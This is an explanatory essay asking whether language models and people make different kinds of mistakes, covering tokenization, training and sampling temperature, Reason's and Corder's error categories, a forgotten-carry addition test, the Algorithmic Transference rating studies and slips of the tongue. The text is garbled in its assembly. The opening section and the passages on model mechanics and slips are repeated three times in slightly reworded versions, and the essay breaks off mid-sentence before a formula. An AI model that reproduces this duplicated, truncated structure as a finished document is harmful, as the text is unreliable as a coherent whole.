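# Do language models and people make different kinds of mistakes?

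## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Models get sums wrong, misdate battles and cite books that don't exist. People do all of this too, and psychologists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether people and models make the same kind of mistake. One common view is that they don't, because a person who errs has usually just slipped and would get it right on another day, while a model's mistakes come from how engineers built and trained it. On this view, any similarity between the two is superficial.

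Judging that answer requires some knowledge of how a language model produces a response and what psychologists and linguists mean by words like "slip" and "mistake".

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Before a model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word, a number or a comma. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next.

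The weights start out random, and training sets them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, engineers run an enormous body of text through the model and compare its prediction at each position with the token that follows. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given "47 + 38 =", it continues with whatever tends to follow such strings in its training text.

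Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers train it further on example conversations, then usually have it produce answers and reward the better ones, based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. So a chatbot is trained to do more than predict the next token, as the philosopher Robert Long points out in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, on his blog Experience Machines. He adds that a system trained only for prediction could still acquire other abilities because they help it predict. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), students build a small chatbot in the same order: tokenization, pretraining, fine-tuning, and then inference, when the finished model answers questions.

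At inference the scores become probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that after "47 + 38 =" only three tokens have any real chance: "85" with a score of 5, "75" with 2 and "95" with 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. At a temperature of 2 they are about 74%, 16% and 10%, and as the temperature approaches zero "85" takes everything. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

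With these scores and a temperature of 1, the same model given the same question will produce 85 most of the time and 75 about once in twenty runs. The model's weights determine that error rate, but chance determines which runs go wrong.

Most products wrap the model in what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and calls outside tools. A model whose harness includes a calculator may never get 47 + 38 wrong, even if the bare model sometimes does. Anyone who talks about "the model's mistakes" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the bare model or the model with its harness.

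### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

Safety researchers still quote the psychologist James Reason's 1990 definition of error, which the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* reproduces. He defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome, provided that the failure is not due to chance. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, repeats his example of a chance failure. If a piece of space debris hits you as you cross the street, you don't reach the other side, but you have made no error.

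An error can lie in the plan or in how it is carried out. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, defined a slip as performing an action that one did not intend. His example in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) is a driver going to the fish store, who follows the familiar road home for almost the whole route and then has to turn off. If the intention to turn isn't active enough at that moment, the driver continues home out of habit without buying any fish.

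Alongside slips, Reason identified lapses, which are failures of memory, such as forgetting to do something. He used "mistake" only for cases in which the action goes to plan but the plan is wrong. The chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives his medical examples. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic with the wrong formula has made a planning mistake by misapplying a rule. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment for a patient with kidney disease, having never learned that one is needed, has made a planning mistake through lack of knowledge.

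Language teachers make a similar distinction, but with the terms reversed. According to the University of Birmingham's *Errors and second language acquisition*, the linguist Pit Corder proposed in 1967 that tutors separate "errors", which come from deficient knowledge, from "mistakes", the occasional slips of a learner who knows the correct form. Corder's "mistake" is roughly Reason's "slip", and Reason's "mistake" is closer to Corder's "error". To avoid confusion, from here on "error" and "mistake" will both mean any output that falls short of a stated standard, and "planning mistake" will mean a mistake in Reason's narrower sense. The broader meaning also avoids assuming a plan, which not everyone will agree a language model has.

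According to the same guide for tutors, many learners' errors are remarkably regular, even though they resemble neither the foreign language nor the learner's own. This matters for models because it shows that a learner can end up with a consistent wrong rule that was not in the lessons.

Corder's distinction rests on a more general one from Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of it on actual occasions. Speakers who know their language still often make false starts and break its rules because of memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention. Outside linguistics, competence has come to mean what any system can do under ideal conditions, and performance what it does on a given occasion. In either sense, competence can't be observed directly. A linguist has to infer it from performance,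 and Chomsky notes that a child learning to speak does too.

### Three claims in one

The common answer bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Human mistakes are accidental.
2. A model's mistakes are built in: they follow from how the model is made or what it has learned, and so tend to recur under the same conditions.
3. Where people and models make similar mistakes, the similarity is only outward.

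Few writers accept all of these claims. Reason rejected the first, and listed the belief that errors are random among his "error myths". According to a summary by United Nations University, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, while models' errors occur at random across subjects. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern usually claimed. Chacón Sartori, writing about computer code, traces human and machine errors to different origins. Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend something close to the third claim, arguing that models reach their judgements by a different process. Studdiford and Lupyan examine the opposite possibility, that the same wrong answer can have a similar cause in people and models. Long thinks that the patterns differ and that the causes "probably" do as well, but he wants people to investigate which errors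 occur and why before they draw lessons from them.

Two popular accounts of the difference disagree about whether language models or people make the random mistakes. This is probably partly because the word "accidental" is ambiguous.

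## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Models get sums wrong, misdate battles and cite books that nobody wrote. People do all of this too, and psychologists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether people and models make the same kind of mistake. One common view is that their mistakes are different in kind and only look alike on the surface. On this view, a person who makes a mistake has usually just slipped and would get it right on another day, while a model's mistakes come from the way engineers built and trained it.

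To judge that answer, readers need some background on how a model produces its output and on what psychologists and linguists mean by words like "slip" and "mistake".

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word, a number or a comma. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next.

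The weights start out random, and training sets them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, engineers run an enormous body of text through the model and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given "47 + 38 =", it will continue with whatever tends to follow such strings in its training text.

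Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers train it further on example conversations, then usually have it generate answers and reward the better ones, as judged by human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Robert Long points out in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, on his blog Experience Machines, that a chatbot is therefore not trained only to predict the next token, and that a system trained only for prediction could still acquire other abilities because they help it predict. The graduate course in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order. Students build a chatbot through tokenization, pretraining, fine-tuning and finally inference, when the finished model answers questions.

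At inference the scores become probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that after "47 + 38 =" only three tokens have any real chance: "85" with a score of 5, "75" with 2 and "95" with 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. At a temperature of 2 they are about 74%, 16% and 10%, and as the temperature approaches zero "85" takes everything. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

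With these scores and a temperature of 1, the same model given the same question will produce 85 most of the time and 75 about once in twenty runs. The weights fix this error rate, but which runs go wrong is random.

Many products wrap the model in what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and calls outside tools. A model whose harness includes a calculator may never get 47 + 38 wrong, even if the bare model sometimes does. Anyone who talks about "the model's mistakes" therefore has to specify whether they mean the bare model or the model with its harness.

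### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

The psychologist James Reason defined an error in 1990 as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome, provided that chance did not cause the failure. Safety courses still quote this definition, which the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* reproduces. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, repeats his example of a failure caused by chance. If a piece of space debris hits you as you cross the street, you don't reach the other side, but you have made no error.

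An error can lie in a person's plan or in how they carry it out. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one of his examples, a driver is going to the fish store, and the route follows the familiar road home except for one turn. If the intention to turn isn't active enough when the driver reaches that point, habit takes over and the driver goes home without buying fish.

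Reason grouped slips with lapses, which are failures of memory, such as forgetting to do something at all. He used "mistake" only for cases in which the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. His medical examples come from the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic with the wrong formula has made a planning mistake by misapplying a rule. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment for a patient with kidney disease, because they never learned that one is needed, has made a planning mistake through lack of knowledge.

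Language teachers draw a similar distinction but swap the words. According to the University of Birmingham's *Errors and second language acquisition*, Corder proposed in 1967 that tutors separate "errors", which come from deficient knowledge, from "mistakes", the occasional slips of a learner who knows the correct form. Corder's "mistake" is thus roughly Reason's "slip", and his "error" is closer to Reason's "mistake". From here on, this report uses "error" and "mistake" interchangeably for any output that falls short of a stated standard, and "planning mistake" for Reason's narrower sense. The wider meaning also doesn't assume that a language model has a plan, which not everyone would accept.

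According to the same guide for tutors, many learners' errors are remarkably regular even though they resemble neither the foreign language nor the learner's own. This matters for models because it means a learner can consistently use a wrong form that never appeared in the lessons.

A more general distinction underlies Corder's. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. Natural speech is full of false starts and broken rules, but nobody concludes that the speakers don't know their language, because memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention also affect what they say. Applied to systems in general, competence is what a system is able to do under ideal conditions, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Linguists can't observe competence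 directly, so they have to infer it from performance. Chomsky notes that a child learning to speak has to do the same.

### Three claims in one

The common answer bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Human mistakes are accidental.
2. A model's mistakes are built in: they follow from how the model is made or what it has learned, and so tend to recur under the same conditions.
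3. Where people and models make similar mistakes, the similarity is only outward.

Few writers accept every part of the claim. Reason listed the belief that human errors are random among his "error myths". According to United Nations University's summary, Schneier and Sanders describe nearly the reverse of the usual pattern, with human errors clustering at the edges of a person's knowledge and models' errors occurring at random across subjects. Chacón Sartori, writing about computer code, traces human and machine errors to different origins. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that models' judgements resemble people's only outwardly, because models reach them by a different process. Studdiford and Lupyan consider the opposite possibility, that the same wrong answer can have a similar cause in people and models. Long thinks that the patterns differ and that the causes "probably" do too, but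 he wants people to find out which errors occur, and in what patterns, before drawing conclusions from them.

Two popular accounts of the difference disagree about whether people or language models make the random errors, partly because the word "accidental" can mean three things. It can mean that the error was random, so nobody could have predicted when it would happen or what form it would take. It can also mean that the error was unintended, or that the person was able to get it right but didn't on this occasion.

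An error can go against a person's competence without being random. Reason once spooned cat food into his teapot while a hungry cat howled at him. He knew how to make tea and hadn't meant to do this, but he insisted that there was nothing random about it. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habits that he carried out in a familiar kitchen, and the cat caught his attention just as he was about to spoon something into a container, so he put in the wrong thing. An old children's game produces a similar error. Someone answers a string of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then has to say what the white of an egg is called. Most people say "yolk" even though they know better, and this is so predictable that the game depends on it. Chomsky left room for such cases when he wrote that errors in applying one's knowledge may be "random or characteristic".

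The junior doctor's case is different. Nobody wanted the overdose, but the doctor did what they meant to do, and the error accurately reflects their competence. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice question they know nothing about may make a random error, which is also consistent with their competence.

Only randomness contrasts cleanly with "built in". Slips are unintended by definition, but they may still follow a pattern.

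### A sum with a forgotten carry

Suppose someone writes 47 + 38 = 75 instead of 85. Seven and eight make fifteen, so the person should have written 5 and carried 1, but they seem to have left out the carry. This could happen in at least two ways. The person may know how to carry but have forgotten to this time, which is a slip. Or they may be following a procedure that has no carrying in it. Psychologists of learning call a wrong procedure that a person follows consistently a bug.

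One wrong answer can't show whether someone slipped or has the bug. Suppose, for illustration, that adults who can add forget a carry once in twenty sums, and that one adult in a hundred has the bug. Out of 10,000 adults, the 100 with the bug will all write 75, and so will 495 of the other 9,900. Someone who writes 75 therefore has about a 17% probability of having the bug. If the same person drops the carry in a second sum, the probability rises to 80%, and after a third it is about 99%. (This assumes that slips are independent, which they wouldn't be if the person were tired.) In a class of seven-year-olds who have just met carrying, where the bug might be common, one wrong answer would be much stronger evidence of it.

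Ten sums with a carry are enough to tell the bug from a slip. If the person has the bug, every answer will be wrong in a predictable way, such as 26 + 57 = 73 and 68 + 19 = 77. If the person only slipped, most answers will be right, with perhaps one wrong. Sums without a carry, like 42 + 36, will come out right in either case, but a few are worth including to check that the person can add at all.

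This test of recurrence also works for models, with one adjustment. A tester has to run each sum several times as well as vary the sums, because a single sample doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. At a temperature near zero, though, repeating the same prompt will mostly produce the same answer, right or wrong, so only varying the sums is informative.

A second test is whether the right answer is available to the system. Corder asked the same question about learners. The tester can ask for the sum again more slowly, set it out in columns, or offer a choice between 75 and 85. If the system then readily gives 85, the original failure was one of performance. But asking again can give the answer away. A person who changes 75 to 85 on hearing "are you sure?" may have recalculated or may only have taken the hint, so the tester should ask the same question after correct answers and see whether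 those change too.

The next test is whether the system can notice its error. People catch many slips as they make them, and Norman concluded that there must be a mechanism that monitors behaviour, separate from the one that selects and carries out the act. He once said "reputation" in a conference discussion, paused, and corrected it to "representation". The diary study *Detection of Everyday Errors* collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes to classify how people realised what they had done. In the sum, someone who forgot a carry can add the column again and see the error, but someone with the bug will get 75 again. Failing to notice an error is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines, though, because people often miss their own planning mistakes. Reason thought these were much harder to detect than slips, since it isn't always obvious what the right plan would have been,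 and people can go on arguing about a mistake even after it has been discovered.

The last test is whether the mistakes have the same cause, since mistakes that look alike may not. Suppose a person and a model both answer 75 when the correct sum is 85. The person forgot the carry, while the model produced a number of about the right size with the right last digit. Researchers could tell these causes apart by setting more sums. The person should have no special trouble with 42 + 36, which has no carry, but a system that estimates the tens might get it wrong. Researchers can also look inside the model directly. Neither method settles how detailed the description of a cause should be. A child and an abacus can both lose a carry, and the cause is the same if it is described as "the 1 never reached the tens column" but different if it is described in terms of neurons and beads.

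None of the four tests measures intention. People disagree about whether a model intends anything, and noticing is about the closest substitute that an experimenter can measure.

### What people conclude from one failure

Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone tests a person or a machine on ten sums. People see or hear about one failure and generalise from it, and they generalise more when a machine made the mistake. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, showed this in 13 preregistered studies with a total of 3,724 participants. In the basic design, participants read a news story about a wrong decision by a government agency. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm in another state was to make a mistake in the same job, and the second group rated the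 same for a different person.

In a study about disability benefits in Arkansas, the average rating was 5.32 for another algorithm and 4.84 for another person. A nationally representative American sample gave average ratings of 4.81 and 4.30 for social security payments, and a sample of people with a background in technology gave 5.30 and 4.78 for fraud checks. The gaps are modest, at about half a point. The ratings for another person were also above the midpoint, so participants didn't dismiss the human failures as one-offs.

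Longoni and colleagues then looked for the reason. One possibility is that people think the clerk was having a bad day but the algorithm failed because of something stable inside it, which is very close to the claim that human errors are accidental and machine errors built in. In a study of 502 people, participants did attribute the algorithm's conduct to internal causes more than the person's, but this did not explain the difference in their predictions, whereas their belief that algorithms are much alike did. Knowing more about algorithms made no difference. Participants were asked why the agent had carried out the task, not why it had failed, so I would not rule out the "bad day" explanation.

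## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Models get sums wrong, misdate battles and cite books that nobody wrote. People do all of this too, but psychologists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the mistakes are of the same kind. One common view is that they are different and that any resemblance is superficial. On this view, people's mistakes are usually slips that they wouldn't make on another day, while a model's mistakes come from the way engineers built and trained it.

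Judging that answer requires some background on how a model produces its output and on what psychologists and linguists mean by words like "slip" and "mistake".

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word, a number or a comma. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

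The weights start out random, and training sets them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, engineers run a huge amount of text through the model and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the average penalty. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given "47 + 38 =", it will continue with whatever tends to follow such strings in its training text.

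Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers train it further on example conversations, then usually have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, as judged by human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. A chatbot is therefore not trained only to predict the next token, as Robert Long points out in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, on his blog Experience Machines. He adds that a system trained only for prediction could still acquire other abilities because they help it predict. The recent graduate course in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has students build a chatbot in the same order: tokenization, pretraining, fine-tuning and finally inference, when the finished model answers questions.

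At inference the scores become probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that after "47 + 38 =" only three tokens have any real chance: "85" with a score of 5, "75" with 2 and "95" with 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. At a temperature of 2 they are about 74%, 16% and 10%, and as the temperature approaches zero "85" takes everything. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

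With these scores and a temperature of 1, the same model given the same question will produce 85 most of the time and 75 about once in twenty runs. Which runs produce the wrong answer is random, but the error rate stays the same because the model's weights are fixed.

Many products wrap the model in what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and calls outside tools. A model whose harness includes a calculator may never get 47 + 38 wrong, even if the bare model sometimes does. Anyone who talks about "the model's mistakes" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the bare model or the model with its harness.

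### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

In 1990, the psychologist James Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome, provided that chance did not cause the failure. Safety courses still quote this definition, and the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* reproduces it. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, repeats Reason's example of a failure caused by chance. If a piece of space debris hits you as you cross the street, you don't reach the other side, but you haven't made an error.

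People can make errors in planning an action or in carrying it out. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as performing an action that one did not intend. In one example, a person is driving to the fish store along a route that mostly follows the familiar road home, but has to turn off at one point. If the intention to turn isn't active enough at that moment, habit takes over and the person drives home instead.

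Reason grouped slips with lapses, which are failures of memory, such as forgetting to do something at all. He used the word "mistake" only for cases in which the action goes exactly to plan but the plan is wrong. His medical examples come from the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic with the wrong formula has made a mistake by misapplying a rule. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, because they never learned that this is necessary, has made a mistake through lack of knowledge.

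Language teachers make a similar distinction but use the words differently. According to the University of Birmingham's *Errors and second language acquisition*, Corder proposed in 1967 that tutors separate "errors", which come from deficient knowledge, from "mistakes", the occasional slips of a learner who knows the correct form. Corder's "mistake" is thus roughly what Reason calls a slip, while his "error" is closer to Reason's "mistake". From here on, "error" and "mistake" both mean any output that falls short of a stated standard, and "planning mistake" means a mistake in Reason's narrower sense. The wider meaning also avoids assuming that a language model has a plan, which not everyone would accept.

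According to the same guide for tutors, many learners' errors are remarkably regular even though they resemble neither the foreign language nor the learner's own. A learner can end up with a consistent wrong form that was not copied from anything in the lessons, and this matters for models too.

A more general distinction underlies Corder's. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it. People who know their language still make many false starts and break its rules when they speak, because of memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention. For systems in general, competence is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Competence can't be observed directly. Chomsky notes that a linguist, like a child learning to speak, has to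 infer it from performance.

### Three claims in one

The common answer bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Human mistakes are accidental.
2. A model's mistakes are built in: they follow from its construction or from what it has learned, and so tend to recur under the same conditions.
3. Where people and models make similar mistakes, the similarity is only outward.

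Few writers accept every part of the claim. Reason listed the belief that human errors are random among his "error myths". As United Nations University summarises their view, Schneier and Sanders say that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge while models' errors occur at random across subjects, which is nearly the reverse of the common claim. Chacón Sartori, writing about computer code, traces human and machine errors to different origins. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that models resemble people only outwardly, because they reach their judgements by a different process. Studdiford and Lupyan consider the opposite possibility, that the same wrong answer can have a similar cause in people and models. Long thinks that the patterns differ and that the causes "probably" do too, but he wants people to find out which errors occur, and in what patterns, before they draw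 lessons from them.

Two popular accounts of the difference disagree about whether people or language models make the random mistakes, partly because "accidental" can mean three things. It can mean random, so that nobody could have predicted when the mistake would happen or what form it would take. It can mean unintended. Or it can mean contrary to competence, where the person was able to get it right but didn't on this occasion.

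Ordinary errors can go against a person's competence without being random. Reason once spooned cat food into his teapot while a hungry cat howled at him. He knew how to make tea, but he insisted that the slip wasn't random. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habits he carried out in a familiar kitchen, and the cat caught his attention just as he was about to spoon something into a container. In an old children's game, someone has to answer a string of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then name the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk". They know better, but the error is so predictable that the game depends on it. Chomsky allowed for such cases when he wrote that errors in applying one's knowledge may be "random or characteristic".

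The junior doctor's error is different again. Nobody wanted the wrong dose, but the doctor did what they meant to do, and the error accurately reflects their competence. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice question they know nothing about may make a random error, but that error doesn't go against their competence either.

Only randomness contrasts clearly with "built in". Slips are unintended by definition, but they could still follow a pattern.

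### A sum with a forgotten carry

Suppose someone writes 47 + 38 = 75 instead of 85. Seven and eight make fifteen, so they should write 5 and carry 1, but they seem to have forgotten the 1. There are at least two possible explanations. They may know how to carry and have forgotten this once, which is a slip. Or they may consistently follow a wrong procedure, such as adding without carrying, which psychologists of learning call a bug.

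We can't tell from a single answer whether someone slipped or has the bug. Suppose, for illustration, that adults who can add forget a carry once in twenty sums, and that one adult in a hundred has the bug. Out of 10,000 adults, the 100 with the bug will all write 75, and so will 495 of the other 9,900. So someone who writes 75 has about a 17% chance of having the bug. If the same person drops the carry in a second sum, the chance rises to 80%, and after a third it is about 99%. This assumes that slips are independent of one another, which wouldn't be true if the person were tired. In a class of seven-year-olds who have just learned carrying, where the bug might be common, one wrong answer would be much stronger evidence of it.

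Ten sums with a carry are enough to tell the bug from a slip. If the person has the bug, every answer will be wrong in a predictable way, such as 26 + 57 = 73 and 68 + 19 = 77. If the person slipped, most answers will be right, with perhaps one wrong. Sums like 42 + 36 come out right either way, but a few are worth including to check that the person can add at all.

This test of recurrence also works for models, with one adjustment. The tester has to run each sum several times as well as vary the sums, because a single sample doesn't show how likely each answer was. At a temperature near zero, repeating a prompt will mostly produce the same answer, right or wrong, so only varying the sums is informative.

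A second test is whether the system can produce the right answer at all, which is what Corder asked about learners. The tester can ask for the sum again more slowly, set it out in columns, or offer a choice between 75 and 85. If the system then readily gives 85, the original mistake was a failure of performance. But these prompts can give the answer away. A person who changes 75 to 85 after hearing "are you sure?" may have recalculated or may only have taken the hint, so the tester should also ask "are you sure?" after correct answers and see whether those change.

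Another test is whether the system can notice its own error. Norman argued that because people catch many slips as they make them, there must be a mechanism that monitors behaviour and is separate from the one that selects and carries out the act. In his own example, he said "reputation" in a conference discussion, paused, and corrected it to "representation". The diary study *Detection of Everyday Errors* used nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes to classify the ways in which people realise they have made an error. Someone who forgot a carry in the sum can see the error by adding the column again, but someone with the bug will get 75 again. Failing to notice an error is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines, though, because people often miss their own planning mistakes. Reason thought these were much harder to detect than slips, since it isn't always obvious what the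 right plan would have been, and people can go on arguing about a mistake even after it is discovered.

The remaining test is whether the mistakes have the same cause or only look alike. Suppose a person and a model both wrongly answer 75 to the same addition problem. The person forgot the carry, while the model estimated the tens and got the last digit right. More sums would reveal the difference. The person would have no special trouble with 42 + 36, which has no carry, but the model might get that wrong too. Researchers can also look inside the model directly. Neither method settles how detailed the description of a cause has to be. For example, a child and an abacus can both lose a carry. The cause is the same if it is described as "the 1 never reached the tens column", but not if it is described in terms of neurons and beads.

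None of the four tests measures intention. Whether a model intends anything is disputed, and noticing is about the closest substitute an experimenter can measure.

### What people conclude from one failure

Outside the laboratory, people usually generalise from one failure they have seen or heard about rather than setting ten sums, and they generalise more when the failure is a machine's. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, showed this difference in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the basic design, participants read a news story about a wrong decision in a public service. Half read that an algorithm had made it and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm or a different person, respectively, was to make a mistake in the same job elsewhere.

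In a study about disability benefits in Arkansas, the average rating was 5.32 for another algorithm and 4.84 for another person. The corresponding ratings were 4.81 and 4.30 in a nationally representative American sample asked about social security payments, and 5.30 and 4.78 in a sample of people with a background in technology asked about fraud checks. The gaps are modest, about half a point, and all of the human ratings are above the midpoint, so participants hardly dismissed the human failures as isolated cases.

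Longoni and colleagues then looked for the reason. People might think that the clerk was having a bad day but that the algorithm failed because of something stable inside it, which is close to the idea that human errors are accidental and machine errors are built in. In a study of 502 people, participants did attribute the algorithm's conduct to internal causes more than they did the person's. However, their belief that algorithms are much alike explained the difference in their predictions, and these attributions did not. Scoring higher on a test of knowledge about algorithms made no difference. Participants rated why the agent had carried out the task, not why it had failed, so this was only a loose test of the "bad day" explanation, which may be more plausible than the result suggests.

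The evidence for perceived similarity is stronger, because another experiment manipulated it. Among 403 participants, those in the ordinary condition gave average ratings of 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Others first read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. They gave 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap also closed when participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a human official who would make the final decision.

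These were benefit calculators and fraud detectors, not chatbots, and the ratings concern whether a failure in one machine carries over to another, not whether it recurs in the same one. That generalisation is probably poor for government systems, since different agencies and contractors build them separately. For language models, it depends on which systems are being compared. Two conversations with the same chatbot may well run on copies of the same weights, in which case a built-in error in one is evidence about the other. Generalising between models from different companies requires separate evidence.

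People also misjudge what an AI's failure on one task implies for other tasks. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) includes an abstract describing laboratory experiments in which participants expected AI to find the same tasks difficult that people do. They inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy and from its successes on tasks that people find hard. Such inferences are usually sound for people, since an adult who can't add 47 and 38 is unlikely to manage calculus. But an AI can fail at an easy task and still perform well overall.

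## Are human mistakes accidental?

Slips of the tongue best support the claim that human mistakes are accidental. The speaker knows the right word, means to say it, and says something else. Linguists have been collecting slips since the 1890s, and a large collection would show no pattern if slips were also random.

### Slips of the tongue

In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, Fromkin (1971) worked mainly from more than 600 English slips that she, her colleagues and her friends had noted down. Many are exchanges, such as "teep a cape" for "keep a tape" and "a laboratory in our own computer" for "a computer in our own laboratory".

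These exchanges follow rules. Sounds keep their position in the syllable, so first consonants swap with first consonants, and vowels don't swap with consonants. Fromkin's data included only two exceptions, "whipser" for "whisper" and "aks" for "ask". When words swap, nouns replace nouns and verbs replace verbs. The result is also pronounceable as English. An exchange attributed to the Reverend Spooner turned "sphinx in moonlight" into "minx in spoonlight". Swapping the sounds without any other change would have given "sfoonlight", but English words very rarely begin with "sf".

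One slip shows the order in which a speaker prepares a phrase. Someone who meant to say "an ice cream cone" said "a kice ream cone". The "k" sound had moved to the front of "ice", and the speaker said "a", which is correct before "kice", instead of "an". So the "k" must have moved before the speaker chose between "a" and "an".

Tiredness is the obvious candidate for an accidental cause. It may well make people slip more often, but Rudolf Meringer's records show no sign that it changes the kind of slip they make. Meringer published thousands of German slips in 1895 and 1908, and noted the time of day and each speaker's health, tiredness and rate of speech. Fromkin quotes a later analysis that found no correlation between any of these and the kind of error.

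Collections like these are limited to the slips that people notice. Fromkin worried about her own "desire" to hear certain kinds, and kept the more unusual ones only if another listener had heard them or the speaker had corrected them. She also compared her collection with about a hundred slips that two other researchers had found in tape recordings, and saw no sharp discrepancies in the kinds of error.

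Merrill Garrett turned such patterns into a theory in 1975. *Word Production*, a chapter that the psychologist Gary Dell co-wrote, describes it as the field's first true theory. Garrett noticed that swapped words are often a phrase apart and the same part of speech, while sounds usually swap between neighbouring words of any part of speech. He concluded that speakers first assign words to roles in the sentence and then, in a separate stage, put the words and their sounds in order.

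Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, found that the sound of a word affects which word a speaker chooses by mistake. Wrongly chosen words tended to sound like the intended ones, and often resembled them in meaning too. Misplaced sounds also tended to produce real words. If the stages were fully separate, sound could not affect word choice, and misplaced sounds should not tend to form real words, because the sound stage would have no access to the vocabulary. They proposed that information leaks between the stages.

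### How the same process produces right and wrong words

Dell built this leakage into a model, which he published in 1986 and simplified in the 1990s. It is a network of units in three layers, for features of meaning, words and speech sounds. Every connection runs in both directions, and each unit has a level of activation. At each time step, the new level of unit $j$ is

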